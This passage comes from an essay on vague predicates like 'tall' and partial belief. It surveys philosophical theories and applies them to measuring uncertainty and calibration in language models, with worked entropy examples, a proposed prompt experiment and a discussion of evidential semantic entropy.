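| Either borderline or clearly tall, equally likely | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either clearly tall or clearly not, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A speaker who is sure that Tek is borderline should therefore have a degree of belief of 0 in both claims, and the original 0.5 is a mistake. Williamson's argument also loses its force, because the degree of belief in its two "if" premises taken together is only 1 − q₀, which is 0 here.

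An example from Richard Dietz's *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth* shows what Field's model adds. Someone may give 0.5 both to "the coin will land heads" and to "the coin is green", while thinking that only the question about the colour might lack a determinate answer. With ordinary probabilities, the credences in the two claims and their negations are all 0.5 and don't show this difference, whereas in Field's model they would.

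But Dietz finds no plausible reading of Q as a measure of belief. Oddly, Q always gives "Tek is tall" and "Tek is determinately tall" the same value, although the second claim is stronger. Field replies that their negations can get different values. Someone who is certain that Tek is a clear borderline case gives 0 to "Tek is not tall" but 1 to "Tek is not determinately tall".

That answers the complaint, but it means no single number expresses the person's attitude to a claim. The model also has trouble with comparisons. A speaker who is sure that Tek and Tim are both borderline has to give 0 to both "Tek is tall" and "Tim is tall", even if "tall" seems to suit Tek a little better.

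### Truth by degrees

Degree theorists keep the comparison by letting truth itself come in degrees. "Tek is tall" might be true to degree 0.5 and "Tim is tall" to degree 0.4. Nicholas J. J. Smith combines this with ordinary uncertainty in a single rule, which makes degree of belief the expected degree of truth:

credence in S = Σ P(w) × S(w)

Here w is a way the world might be, P(w) is how likely the speaker thinks it is, and S(w) is how true the sentence would be in that case. If the speaker didn't know Tek's height, thought 1.80 and 1.95 metres equally likely and counted 1.95 metres as clearly tall, the credence would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Once the speaker knows Tek is 1.80 metres tall, only one possibility remains and the credence is 0.5. On Smith's view, 0.5 is then the correct credence, even though the speaker has no doubt about any fact.

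Keefe objects that two people can know all the facts and still differ in how strongly they believe a vague sentence. If Bob and Cam both know Tek's height but Bob is more generous with the word "tall", it is natural to say that Bob believes "Tek is tall" more strongly. But Smith's rule gives them the same credence, because it multiplies by the sentence's actual degree of truth. A referee suggested that ordinary probability has the same feature, since the believer doesn't decide whether a sentence is true in a given possible world either. Keefe answers that the believer still decides how likely each world is. Under Smith's rule, a believer who knows the height has nothing left to decide. Using Bob's own estimate of the degree of truth would solve the problem, but then his belief would no longer be derived from the meaning of "tall".

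Compound sentences cause further trouble. Smith, like most degree theorists, gives "A and B" the lower of the two values, "A or B" the higher, and "not A" 1 minus the value of A. If "Tek is tall" has a value of 0.5, so does "Tek is tall and Tek is not tall", and a well-informed speaker should half-believe a contradiction. Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book, finds this implausible. Smith's definition of logical consequence preserves the classical rules, under which a contradiction implies everything. Williams points out that people would normally take such a logic as a reason to reject contradictions outright rather than half-believe them.

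Williams also notes that if "Tek is tall" is true to degree 0.5, the right response need not be a credence of 0.5. It might instead be a disposition to judge him tall half the time and not tall the other half. A language model that answers "tall" in five of ten samples behaves like this, whatever its credence.

Dorothy Edgington avoids half-true contradictions by giving her degrees the structure of probabilities. She calls them verities and describes them as degrees of closeness to clear truth. As Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, explains, the rule for conjunctions is

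v(A and B) = v(A) × v(B given A)

where v(B given A) is the value B would have if we decided to count A as definitely true. If we count Tim as tall, we have to count Tek as tall too, so "Tim and Tek are both tall" has a verity of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. "Tim is tall and Tek is not" has a verity of 0.

Edgington uses verities to solve the sorites paradox, in which many small steps lead to an absurd conclusion. In a line of 4,000 men, the first is seven feet tall and each of the others is a hundredth of an inch shorter than the man before him. "If this man is tall, so is the next" has a verity just below 1 at every step. The verity of a valid argument's conclusion can fall short of 1 by at most the sum of its premises' shortfalls. Thousands of tiny shortfalls can add up to 1, so the argument can be valid even though the last man, who is under four feet, is clearly not tall.

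Keefe replies that the paradox needs only one general premise, that anyone a hundredth of an inch shorter than a tall man is also tall. This premise has a verity of 0 but seems just as convincing as the individual steps. Edgington thinks the individual steps are more basic. But people haven't formed a separate opinion about each man in the series, so Keefe is probably right that they accept the steps because they accept the general premise.

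Decock and Douven (2017) note that Edgington does not explain where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities. They suggest that verities derive from how our concepts relate to one another in a conceptual space.

### Being pulled both ways

If you are about to toss two fair coins, your credence that both will land heads should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now suppose that one coin is borderline shiny and the other borderline old, and that after inspecting them you half-believe "this one is shiny" and half-believe "that one is old". John MacFarlane uses this example in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* to explain a proposal by Stephen Schiffer. It does not seem irrational to half-believe the conjunction too, but if these were ordinary credences in unrelated claims, your credence in the conjunction should be 0.25.

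Schiffer concludes that there are two kinds of partial belief. The standard kind reflects uncertainty and obeys the laws of probability. Vagueness-related partial belief reflects ambivalence, and it gives a conjunction the lower of its two parts' values instead of their product. The speaker's 0.5 for Tek is vagueness-related. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, lists other differences. If our language were perfectly precise, we would have only the standard kind. Someone who half-believes that it will rain thinks rain is fairly likely and that better evidence might exist, but someone looking at Tek does not think he is fairly likely to be tall, or that a closer look would help.

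If Schiffer is right, there is a problem for epistemicism, the view that vague words like "fat" and "bald" have hidden boundaries. Wright describes a man who gradually loses his hair and gains weight. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in each of the precise claims "he weighs more than 220 pounds" and "he has fewer than 7,000 hairs" should give their conjunction only 0.36 if the claims are independent. "He is fat and he is bald" seems to require no such reduction. But if epistemicism is true, both pairs of claims involve the same kind of ignorance, and we should treat them alike.

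An epistemicist could reply that people are reasoning badly about the vague conjunction. Wright's later essay *On the Characterisation of Borderline Cases* describes a competent English speaker who believes in hidden boundaries and does multiply their confidences in the conjuncts. This person may be wrong about philosophy but still understands the word "bald". So even if most people have the attitude Schiffer describes, they don't need it to understand vague words.

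Schiffer's rules fail when the claims are related. In an example MacFarlane adapts from Keefe, someone who half-believes "Tek is tall" also half-believes "Tek is not tall". If they believe "Tim is tall" to degree 0.4, then "Tim is tall and Tek is tall" and "Tim is tall and Tek is not tall" both get 0.4, the lower of 0.4 and 0.5. But Tek is taller than Tim, so the second conjunction should get 0. MacFarlane also finds that the rules are inconsistent. A person's standard and vagueness-related beliefs in a claim and its negation are supposed to add up to 1, but in one case, with two unrelated claims about baldness and height, the values for the conjunction and its negation add up to only 0.97.

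A rule that uses only the values of the parts can't give both 0.5 for "shiny and old" and 0 for "tall and not tall", because all the parts have the value 0.5. Edgington's rule correctly gives 0 for the contradiction, but it gives 0.25 for the coins if deciding to call one shiny doesn't affect whether the other is old. Counting sharpenings gives 0.5 for the coins only if a strict reading of "shiny" always goes with a strict reading of "old", and nothing about either word suggests that it should.

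Schiffer gives another argument against theories on which a borderline claim is neither true nor false. If people recognised that a claim had this status, they should not be tempted to call it true or false, but they feel pulled both ways. MacFarlane replies on behalf of degree theories that "It is true that Tek is tall" can have the same degree of truth as "Tek is tall". At 0.5, it is then as correct to call the claim true as to call it false, so we should expect people to be ambivalent.

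### Sentences that are never quite true

Braun and Sider (2007), in *Vague, So Untrue*, deny that any vague sentence is true, even "a man with no hairs on his head is bald". They argue that a sentence needs a single meaning to be true or false, and a vague word has many equally good candidates. "Tall" could mean "at least 1.78 metres tall" or "at least 1.82 metres tall", and the way people use the word doesn't determine which. This view resembles supervaluationism, except that it counts a sentence that is true on every candidate meaning as only "approximately true".

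In daily life, speakers ignore the vagueness and treat approximate truth as good enough. They can't do this with Tek, a borderline case, because some of the propositions the sentence could express are true and others are false. A speaker who knows Tek's height has a credence of 1 in the true ones and 0 in the false ones. The 0.5 is therefore not a credence in any single proposition, although it could describe how the propositions are divided between true and false.

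One objection is that the theory draws its own sharp line between legitimate and illegitimate candidates. Braun and Sider reply that "legitimate" is vague as well, so their own statements of the theory are also only approximately true. This reply is consistent, but it leaves the 0.5 without an exact basis, because the set of candidates has no exact boundary.

### Fuzzy truth and errors in metres

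Richard Ngo's 2024 essay *Why I'm Not a Bayesian* started a debate about similar questions among several AI researchers on the forum LessWrong. Bayesians assign credences to propositions that are either true or false, but Ngo argued that many claims are only more or less true and should have "fuzzy" truth values between 0 and 1. For example, the claim that something is large can be more or less true depending on its size, and "There is a shop 500 metres from my house" may be roughly true but strictly false. Ngo admitted that he didn't know what it means for a claim to be a certain percentage true, and he mainly wanted to judge whole models of the world rather than single sentences. A spherical model of the Earth, for instance, is useful and close to the truth, although taken literally it rules out mountains.

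John Wentworth replied that fuzzy truth values are a step in the wrong direction. The error in the claim about the shop is a distance, so we should ask how many metres off the claim is, which we can't learn from a degree of truth. "Large" has several readings, and we can't tell from a single number which one the speaker meant. Wentworth would treat the meaning as an unknown variable and assign probabilities to its possible values.

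Ngo objected that sometimes there is nothing to find out. For example, a friend who predicts that humanity will be extinct in 100 years may never have considered whether people uploaded to computers would count as human. Wentworth accepted that the variable could remain uncertain even if we knew every physical fact, just as temperature in a simple statistical model of a gas stays slightly uncertain even when we know every particle's velocity.

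Abram Demski defended fuzzy logic as a step in the right direction. Its values rank cases, and the context determines how high a value has to be for the word to apply. We may not know where baldness begins, but anyone who calls Jeff bald may have to call Sid bald too. Demski also argued that values between true and false help with paradoxes such as "This sentence is false", which can't be simply true or false but can have a value of 1/2.

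Wentworth is right about the shop, because "off by 40 metres" is more informative than "92% true". But in Tek's case there is no error in metres left to report. Wentworth's approach would make the 0.5 a probability about what "tall" means. That resembles epistemicism without the hidden fact, so Wentworth would still need to explain what the probability is a probability of. Demski's ordering correctly puts Tek above Tim but doesn't explain why Tek's value is 0.5. If only the order matters, it could just as well be 0.25, because squaring every value preserves the order.

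### Scoring a claim with no agreed outcome

Checking calibration requires outcomes, which are easy to get for forecasts of rain, but for claims about 100 men like Tek, somebody first has to decide what counts as correct.

| View | What to compare the 0.5 with | What it means when raters disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | A right answer that nobody can know | One side is wrong |
| Supervaluationism | Nothing, because the claim is neither true nor false | They draw the boundary in different acceptable places |
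| Field | Nothing, because there is no determinate answer | They are answering a question that has no determinate answer |
| Smith, Edgington | A value between 0 and 1 | They have rounded that value up or down |
| Schiffer | Nothing, because the 0.5 is not a forecast | They have resolved the same ambivalence differently |
| Braun and Sider | Nothing, because the claim is not even approximately true or false | They have different candidate meanings in mind |

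On the epistemic view, calibration on borderline claims makes sense but nobody can measure it. On Field's view, a speaker can have 0 confidence in both "Tek is tall" and "Tek is not tall". Software that computes the confidence in "not tall" as 1 minus the confidence in "tall" will misread the 0 for "tall" as certainty that Tek is not tall. Braun and Sider's view, applied literally, would count every vague claim as untrue, so a model would get the best score by having no confidence in any of them. A sensible scorer would count approximately true claims as true and leave out the borderline ones.

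Betting, another standard way to measure credence, has the same difficulty. According to Keefe, Smith thinks it is irrational to bet on a borderline claim because nobody could settle the bet. Smith also considers bets that pay out in proportion to how true the claim is. Keefe objects that these would be unworkable because people could not agree on the payout.

The outcomes in test sets for language models usually come from human raters. Suppose six out of ten raters call Tek tall. The table shows the Brier score (the squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better) under three ways of using their answers.

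| Confidence in "tall" | Against the majority's answer | Average against each rater's answer | Against the share who said "tall" (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Treating the majority's answer as correct rewards complete confidence. If people split six to four in favor of "tall" for each of the 100 men, every man would count as tall, and a speaker who gave each a confidence of 0.5 would seem badly underconfident. This might be reasonable if there were a hidden boundary and most people judged correctly which side each man was on, but epistemicists have no independent way to check that.

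The share of raters who apply a vague word to a man may not measure how true the claim is, although treating a share of 0.6 as the degree of truth looks like the degree theorist's method. Bob and Cam may differ only because one uses the word more generously, so the share may reflect their habits with the word. A different group of raters could give a different share for the same man.

Scoring against each rater's answer also favours a confidence of 0.6, for a simpler reason. The model is then forecasting whether a randomly chosen rater will call Tek tall, which has a definite answer under any theory of vagueness. Its forecast can be well or badly calibrated, but it is about people's verdicts. If exactly six in ten people would call Tek tall, a model that was certain of both that proportion and his height would still report 0.6.

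Some tests may not need a single right answer. Wright argues that competent speakers are entitled to either verdict on a borderline case, so a speaker can call Tek tall or not tall without showing any sign of a mistake. A test based on this view would accept both answers for Tek and penalise wrong answers only in cases where just one verdict is permissible, such as a man who is two metres tall.

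## Telling an unknown fact from an unsettled boundary

A model that calls Tek tall in half its answers may be unsure of his height, of where "tall" begins, or of both. Linguists have a way to represent heights and boundaries together, which lets us ask how much of the model's uncertainty comes from each.

### Pairs of heights and thresholds

*The Dynamics of Vagueness* (Barker, 2002) represents what people in a conversation still consider possible as a set of candidates. Each candidate specifies both the facts, such as Feynman's height, and the minimum height that counts as "tall". Anyone who accepts "Feynman is tall" discards the candidates in which Feynman is shorter than that minimum.

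In Barker's first example, everyone knows that the threshold for "tall" is 180 cm, but Feynman could be 177, 179, 181 or 183 cm tall. "Feynman is tall" rules out 177 and 179, so it gives information about his height. In the second example, everyone at a party knows that Feynman is 181 cm tall, and a visitor asks what counts as tall locally. The threshold could be 178, 180, 182 or 184 cm. "Feynman is tall" now rules out 182 and 184, so the visitor learns how people there use the word but nothing new about Feynman's height.

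Usually people are unsure of both. Combining the four heights with the four thresholds gives sixteen pairs, and the sentence sorts them like this:

| Height | Threshold 178 | Threshold 180 | Threshold 182 | Threshold 184 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 183 | stays | stays | stays | goes |
| 181 | stays | stays | goes | goes |
| 179 | stays | goes | goes | goes |
| 177 | goes | goes | goes | goes |

Six pairs of height and threshold remain possible. Feynman's height could be 179 cm and the threshold could be 182 cm, but not both. Separate lists of heights and thresholds could not record this restriction. Someone who later learns that Feynman is 179 cm tall must also conclude that the threshold is 178 cm.

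Barker points out that measurements work differently. "Feynman is 181 cm tall" rules out other heights for Feynman but no thresholds for "tall", and "Bill is taller than Feynman" also gives no information about what counts as tall. So one can, in principle, settle the fact without settling the boundary.

### Unknown or undecided

For Barker, someone who is unsure of the threshold is ignorant of a feature of the conversation. MacFarlane (2020), in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, keeps the pairs but rejects this description. On his view, the second member of each pair is a plan for using the word, and people who know a man's height but hesitate to call him tall have not yet decided where to draw the line. The idea of pairing facts with plans comes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who used it to explain claims about what one ought to do.

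MacFarlane's main evidence is what sounds right. Suppose we know exactly how tall Miguel is, and he is a borderline case.

| Sounds odd | Sounds natural |
|---|---|
| Miguel might be tall. | We could count Miguel as tall. |
| Miguel is probably tall. | We should probably count Miguel as tall. |
| I can't tell whether Miguel is tall. | I can't decide whether to count Miguel as tall. |

The pattern reverses when a fact is unknown. If we can only judge the height of a pole by eye, "Miguel might be taller than that pole" sounds natural, but "We could count Miguel as taller than that pole" sounds strange. People talk about the pole's height as something to find out, rather than something to choose, as they do with the threshold.

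An earlier paper, MacFarlane's *Vagueness as Indecision*, shows how much choice speakers have over what counts as "large". Eleven apples with diameters from 52 to 92 mm lie on a table. If someone asks for "the large one", you hand over the 92 mm apple. If they ask for "the four large ones", you hand over the four that measure 83 mm or more. Both requests use "large" correctly, and until the speaker chose one, there was no fact about which apples were the large ones.

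Epistemicists hold that vague words have exact but unknowable boundaries. *Williamson on Epistemicism* (Dorr 2005) sets out one of their replies, a short argument by Timothy Williamson. The sentence "TW is thin" is either true or false, and we don't know which, so we are ignorant of something. MacFarlane can accept that the sentence is true or false, because any complete plan for using "thin" would draw a line somewhere. But the sentence is true on some plans and false on others, and until people choose a plan there is nothing for them to be ignorant of.

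Another reply is that we can understand a threshold without knowing its value. Most people understand the claim that the Willis Tower is taller than the Empire State Building without knowing either building's height. In the same way, "George is tall" could mean that George's height exceeds the threshold, whatever it is. MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, accepts that this would work if something picked out the threshold, as the building picks out its own height. But speakers rarely have an exact threshold in mind, and the apple example shows that the context doesn't supply one. Calling it "the threshold in play here" doesn't help, just as it doesn't help to tell a confused listener that "that" refers to whatever the speaker meant by "that".

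Epistemicists also point out that their rivals have hidden boundaries. If truth comes in degrees, for example, there must be a shortest person who is tall to degree 1, and nobody knows who it is. MacFarlane agrees and counts this against degree theories, but his own account has a hidden boundary too. At any point in a conversation there is a lowest height that everyone already accepts as tall, say 182 cm, and perhaps nobody knows that it is the lowest. MacFarlane considers this harmless because the boundary is only in what people have accepted so far. That seems right, but his account still doesn't meet the standard set in the 2019 paper, that a theory's only boundaries should be ones that speaker and hearer normally both know.

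The sentences about Miguel are good evidence of how people think about thresholds. "The number of stars might be even" sounds fine, although nobody will ever count them. This counts against the epistemicist reply that "Miguel might be tall" sounds odd only because it suggests that someone could find out. A better reply for the epistemicist is that people could be wrong about their own words. MacFarlane's argument is fairly safe from this reply because it concerns communication, which depends on what people take for granted.

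But some thresholds are unknown to the person asking. The visitor at Barker's party wants to learn a local custom, and the other guests can explain it. Égré thinks vagueness usually combines both factors, and gives someone judging "Safia is tall" a joint probability distribution over Safia's height and the threshold. In Égré's example, the threshold follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so a man of 180 cm is tall with probability 0.5 and a man of 185 cm with probability 0.84. These numbers make sense as guesses about how other people will use the word. They are harder to interpret when a man is still a borderline case after everyone has said all they have to say about his height and the word "tall".

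### Borderline cases as practical questions

Williams, in *Vagueness as Indecision* (2016), a reply with the same title as MacFarlane's paper, explores the similar idea that being unsure whether a borderline thing is red, or large, is being unsure whether to treat it that way. In an example Williams takes from Daniel Elstein, a cook following a meringue recipe has to whip egg whites until they just form stiff peaks and then add sugar. A cook who wonders whether the peaks are "really" just stiff should ask instead whether adding the sugar now will make good meringues.

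The purpose of a boundary sometimes limits where people can draw it. In a paint shop, a tin of orangey-red paint can go on either the red or the orange shelf, but not with the greens. At the other extreme, whether an old man counts as the same person as a young war criminal may decide whether he goes to prison. A local custom would not settle that question, because we could still ask whether the custom was just. A chatbot that has to say whether a fever is "high" is in a position closer to the cook's, because the best place for the line depends on what the reader will do next.

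Williams also finds a gap in MacFarlane's account. Someone could plan to count apples over 15 cm as large if a coin lands heads, and only those over 20 cm if it lands tails. The plan covers every case but has no single threshold, so it doesn't fit into Barker's pairs. Williams suspects that we reject such plans because following them would sometimes mean calling a large apple "not large", or the reverse. That explanation assumes there is a truth about which apples are large, an assumption MacFarlane wanted to do without.

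The objection matters more for language models than for people. A model that picks its words at random may call a 180 cm man tall in one answer and not tall in the next by chance alone. Treating its answers as a spread over thresholds therefore assumes that they vary because its threshold for "tall" varies, and that assumption needs checking.

### Three speakers who all give 0.5

If thresholds can have probabilities, we can calculate how much doubt comes from the fact and how much from the boundary. Consider three speakers, each of whom is asked about one man:

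- Speaker A knows that the man is 180 cm tall and spreads the threshold evenly between 175 and 185 cm.
- Speaker B knows that the threshold is 180 cm and spreads the man's height evenly between 175 and 185 cm.
- Speaker C knows neither, and spreads both evenly and independently over the same range.

All three give "tall" a probability of 0.5, so the entropy over "tall" and "not tall" is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. All of A's entropy comes from the unsettled boundary, and all of B's comes from the unknown height.

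Now suppose C learns the height, h. The probability that the threshold is no higher than h is

p = (h − 175) / 10

If the man is 184 cm tall, p is 0.9 and the entropy falls to 0.33. If he is 180 cm tall, p is still 0.5 and the entropy doesn't fall at all. Since every height in the range is equally likely, every value of p from 0 to 1 is too, and the average entropy that remains is

∫₀¹ [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] dp = 0.5

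Learning the height therefore removes 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats on average. By symmetry, so does learning the threshold.

| Speaker | Learning only the height removes | Learning only the threshold removes | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| B | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

Learning both the height and the threshold removes all of C's uncertainty, so the remaining 0.31 nats belong to neither alone. If C learns the height first, the height accounts for 0.19 nats and the threshold for 0.50. If C learns the threshold first, the two figures swap. We could split the 0.31 equally, giving the height and the threshold 0.35 each, but this split would be a convention.

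The leftover arises because "tall" depends on how two quantities compare. An extreme case is whether two fair coins have landed the same way up. After seeing one coin, you are still as unsure of the answer as before, and you know it only once you have seen both, so none of the uncertainty can be attributed to either coin alone.

The problem shrinks when one quantity is much better known than the other. Suppose C had narrowed the height to between 179 and 181 cm but still spread the threshold over the full 10 cm. Learning the height alone would then remove less than 0.01 nats, and learning the threshold alone would remove 0.59. Only the remaining 0.09 would depend on which we learned first, so the threshold would account for at least 0.59 of the 0.69 in either order.

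### If thresholds have no probabilities

MacFarlane would reject the calculation for A and C because it averages over thresholds. A person can estimate how likely they are to draw the line at a given point, but that is a prediction about their own behaviour. In one of MacFarlane's examples, Mary wants to live in the country if she takes up farming and in the city if she takes up the arts. She is 80% likely to choose the arts. Her preference depends on a decision she hasn't made, so it doesn't follow that there is an 80% chance she already prefers the city.

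What remains is a separate probability for each possible threshold, which the speaker's beliefs about the height determine. For the three speakers, this gives a range:

| Speaker | Probability of "tall", over the possible thresholds | Entropy, over the possible thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| C | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.69 |

A's entropy is now zero. A knows which side of the line the man is on, wherever it puts the line, so it has no doubt about content and still has to choose only a threshold. B is unaffected. For C, a threshold of 175 or 185 cm removes all the doubt, and a threshold of 180 cm leaves 0.69 nats of doubt about the height. The 0.31 disappears because it came from averaging over thresholds.

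Ranges are often narrow enough to ignore. MacFarlane's example is the claim that a hotel lobby will have some soft chairs, which is likely to be true wherever "soft" begins. If C considered only thresholds between 179 and 181 cm, the probability of "tall" would lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and the entropy between 0.67 and 0.69. Sometimes there is no range. If a man is equally likely to be 180 or 200 cm tall, and the threshold is between 185 and 195 cm, the probability of "tall" is exactly 0.5 wherever the threshold falls.

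### What experiments have measured

Experiments on language models and vague words have not been designed to separate the two sources of doubt. *VAQUUM* (2025) comes fairly close for words such as "few" and "many". It pairs images with object counts and people's judgements of how acceptable various descriptions are. Vision-language models partly matched people's judgements. Instruction-tuned models generally matched them better, but the level of agreement depended on the testing method.

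In these experiments the researchers know the count, but the model has to estimate it from the image. A model's uncertainty about whether "many" applies may come from uncertainty about the number or about the word. Writing the number into the prompt would help separate the two. It might not be enough, because *VAQUUM* also examines the influence of how much of the image the objects fill and their normal size.

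*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) studies unsettled boundaries in word meaning. It gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku instructions containing one of ten intensity words and recorded the resulting numerical allocations. The model compressed the scale, so words meant to express different intensities led to similar numbers. There is no human comparison yet, so we can't tell whether English speakers also treat these words as similar.

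A model can also state a threshold directly. In *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), a language model translating descriptions into program code turned "only a few" into "3 or fewer", though its instructions contained no example of the phrase. Repeating such a translation many times would produce a spread of thresholds. By MacFarlane's argument, that spread would show where the model tends to draw the line, not the probability that the line is at any particular number.

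### Fixing the height or the threshold in the prompt

A more direct test would supply the missing information and measure the spread that remains. Nobody seems to have published results from a test of this kind, so what follows is a proposal. The researcher asks a model many times whether Tek is tall for an adult man, allowing only "yes" or "no" so that differences in wording don't count. There are four versions of the prompt, and models that behaved like the three speakers would give these entropies:

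| What the prompt supplies | Like A | Like B | Like C, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither height nor threshold | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The height | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The threshold | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a control. If a model's answers still vary when it has both numbers, it is making mistakes in comparing them, and similar mistakes probably inflate the other rows.

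For the second row, using only Tek's true height could mislead. If it were 180 cm, a model like C would still have an entropy of 0.69 and look like A. The researcher should instead ask the model for Tek's height many times, put each answer into a new prompt and average the resulting entropies. As a check, the average probability of "yes" over these heights should equal the probability of "yes" when the prompt contains no height. If the first is 0.8 and the second 0.5, the model's answers about "tall" don't come from its estimates of Tek's height, and the calculation doesn't apply. The model may have learned to associate Tek with the word "tall" without having any estimate in centimetres.

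The third row doesn't require this averaging, because the researcher can set the threshold at 175, 180 and 185 cm in turn and report the entropy for each. The results give the range of entropies consistent with MacFarlane's view. This test is the safer of the two because it works whether or not thresholds have probabilities.

Both tests require each number to change only what it is supposed to change. A user who sets the cut-off at 180 cm probably has someone of about that height in mind, so the cut-off may shift the model's estimate of Tek's height. The researcher can check this by asking for Tek's height with and without the cut-off in the prompt. The answers should be the same. Mentioning a height could likewise shift the model's threshold, even though the sentence does not redefine it.

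The prompt should also specify the comparison group. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses the example of Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall. Malik is tall for his age but not for a human being, and normally the speaker's intention determines which comparison is meant. The paper argues that language models have no such intentions, so the meaning of "tall" in a model's output is indeterminate unless the user's prompt supplies a comparison group. Whether or not models have intentions, leaving the group open adds another source of variation, unrelated to Tek's height or to where "tall" begins among adult men.

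One more test addresses Williams's coin. If a model uses a single threshold within each response, it can never call a 179 cm man tall and a 180 cm man not tall. If it decides each case separately, calling the first man tall with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.5, it will make that pair of judgments 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. The researcher can ask about every height from 175 to 185 cm in one prompt and check whether the answers switch from "no" to "yes" only once. A single switch would not prove that the model had a threshold before it answered, because its earlier answers are part of the input for the later ones. It may have had no threshold until it gave its first answer and then kept to it, which is how MacFarlane describes people deciding where to draw a line.

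## Answers at different levels of detail

The year 1879 has exact boundaries, unlike "tall", but the answer "1879" raises a different problem when the same model also answers "March 1879". The second answer is more specific but compatible with the first, since anyone born in March 1879 was born in 1879. Semantic entropy cannot represent this relationship because it treats answers in different classes as incompatible.

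### Counting agreement as doubt

Mutual entailment puts "March 1879" and "1879" in separate classes, because the first entails the second but the second doesn't entail the first. Suppose a model, asked when Einstein was born, answers "1879" with probability 0.5, "March 1879" with probability 0.3 and "14 March 1879" with probability 0.2. The semantic entropy is 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes, although all three answers are true and consistent with each other.

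The looser rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies avoids this mistake, but it can put "March 1879" and "June 1879" in one class when "1879" comes first, which hides a real disagreement.

A broader claim is always at least as probable as a narrower one that entails it:

P(1879) = P(March 1879) + P(1879, but not March)

The last term can't be negative, so the year can't be less probable than the month. The probabilities of strings don't follow this rule. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT for Mark Bils's date of birth, and its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. Bils was born on 1 December 1958, so only the year was right in each of these answers. A model like this may almost never answer with just "1958", but its credence in the year must be at least as high as its credence in any of the dates.

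If those three dates were the only answers and equally probable, the entropy would be 1.10 nats over dates and zero over years. Both figures are correct, but the first measures uncertainty about the exact date and the second measures uncertainty about the year. When every answer is a full date, the chain rule says that the entropy over dates equals the entropy over years plus the average entropy of dates within a year. The rule no longer applies when some answers give a date and others only a year, because "1958" is not one of the dates.

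### Giving probability to sets

Evidence theory, which Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book, can handle such mixtures. It assigns probability, which it calls mass, to sets of possibilities as well as to single ones. Mass on a set means the truth is somewhere in the set and the evidence doesn't narrow it down further. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language models.

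In their example, the question is whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial" for, and the correct answer is George VI. The software samples five answers, records their probabilities and checks which answers entail which. "George vi" and "george VI" entail each other, so they form one class. "Queen elizabeth ii" entails "queen elizabeth" but not the reverse, so the software keeps them in separate classes and records the one-way entailment.

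Next, it lists possibilities that exclude one another, just finely enough to represent the links. Here there are five: George VI, Elizabeth II, any other Elizabeth, Edward VIII and anyone else. Each class of answers corresponds to a set of these possibilities and receives the probability of its strings. Whatever probability remains belongs to answers that the sample missed, and it goes to the set of all five. The example has two cases, which differ in how much the sample missed:

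| Answers | Set of possibilities | Mass, case 1 | Mass, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "george vi", "george VI" | George VI | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| "queen elizabeth ii" | Elizabeth II | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "queen elizabeth" | Elizabeth II, any other Elizabeth | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "edward viii" | Edward VIII | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Not sampled | All five | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Semantic entropy can't tell these cases apart. It rescales the four observed classes to add up to 1, which gives 0.625 and three times 0.125 in both cases. The entropy of these shares is 1.55 bits, or 1.07 nats. (The paper prints 2 bits, which would be right for four equally probable classes.)

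To get an entropy from the masses, the method first divides each set's mass equally among its members:

BetP(θ) = Σ m(A) / |A|, over all sets A that contain θ

Here θ is one possibility, m(A) is the mass of set A, and |A| is the number of possibilities in it. In case 1, Elizabeth II gets 0.1 from her own set, half of the 0.1 for "queen elizabeth", and a fifth of the 0.2 for unsampled answers, for a total of 0.19.

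| Possibility | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.540 | 0.370 |
| Elizabeth II | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| Any other Elizabeth | 0.090 | 0.145 |
| Edward VIII | 0.140 | 0.170 |
| Anyone else | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The entropy is now higher in case 2, as it should be when the sample has missed most of the distribution. Nearly all of the gap comes from the unsampled answers, and almost none from the one-way link between the two Elizabeth answers. If we treat "queen elizabeth" as a rival to "queen elizabeth ii", as semantic entropy does, and keep everything else the same, the two figures are 1.86 and 2.20 bits.

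### Better scores, for which reason?

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested the method on ten models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using 500 questions from each of four question sets. Each model gave five brief answers per question. Across the 40 combinations of model and question set, the method beat each of seven alternatives significantly more often than not. Its margins over semantic entropy were small. For the instruction-tuned Falcon 40B, the AUROC rose from 0.786 to 0.804 on TriviaQA and from 0.727 to 0.740 on Natural Questions, with a margin of error of two to three points on each figure.

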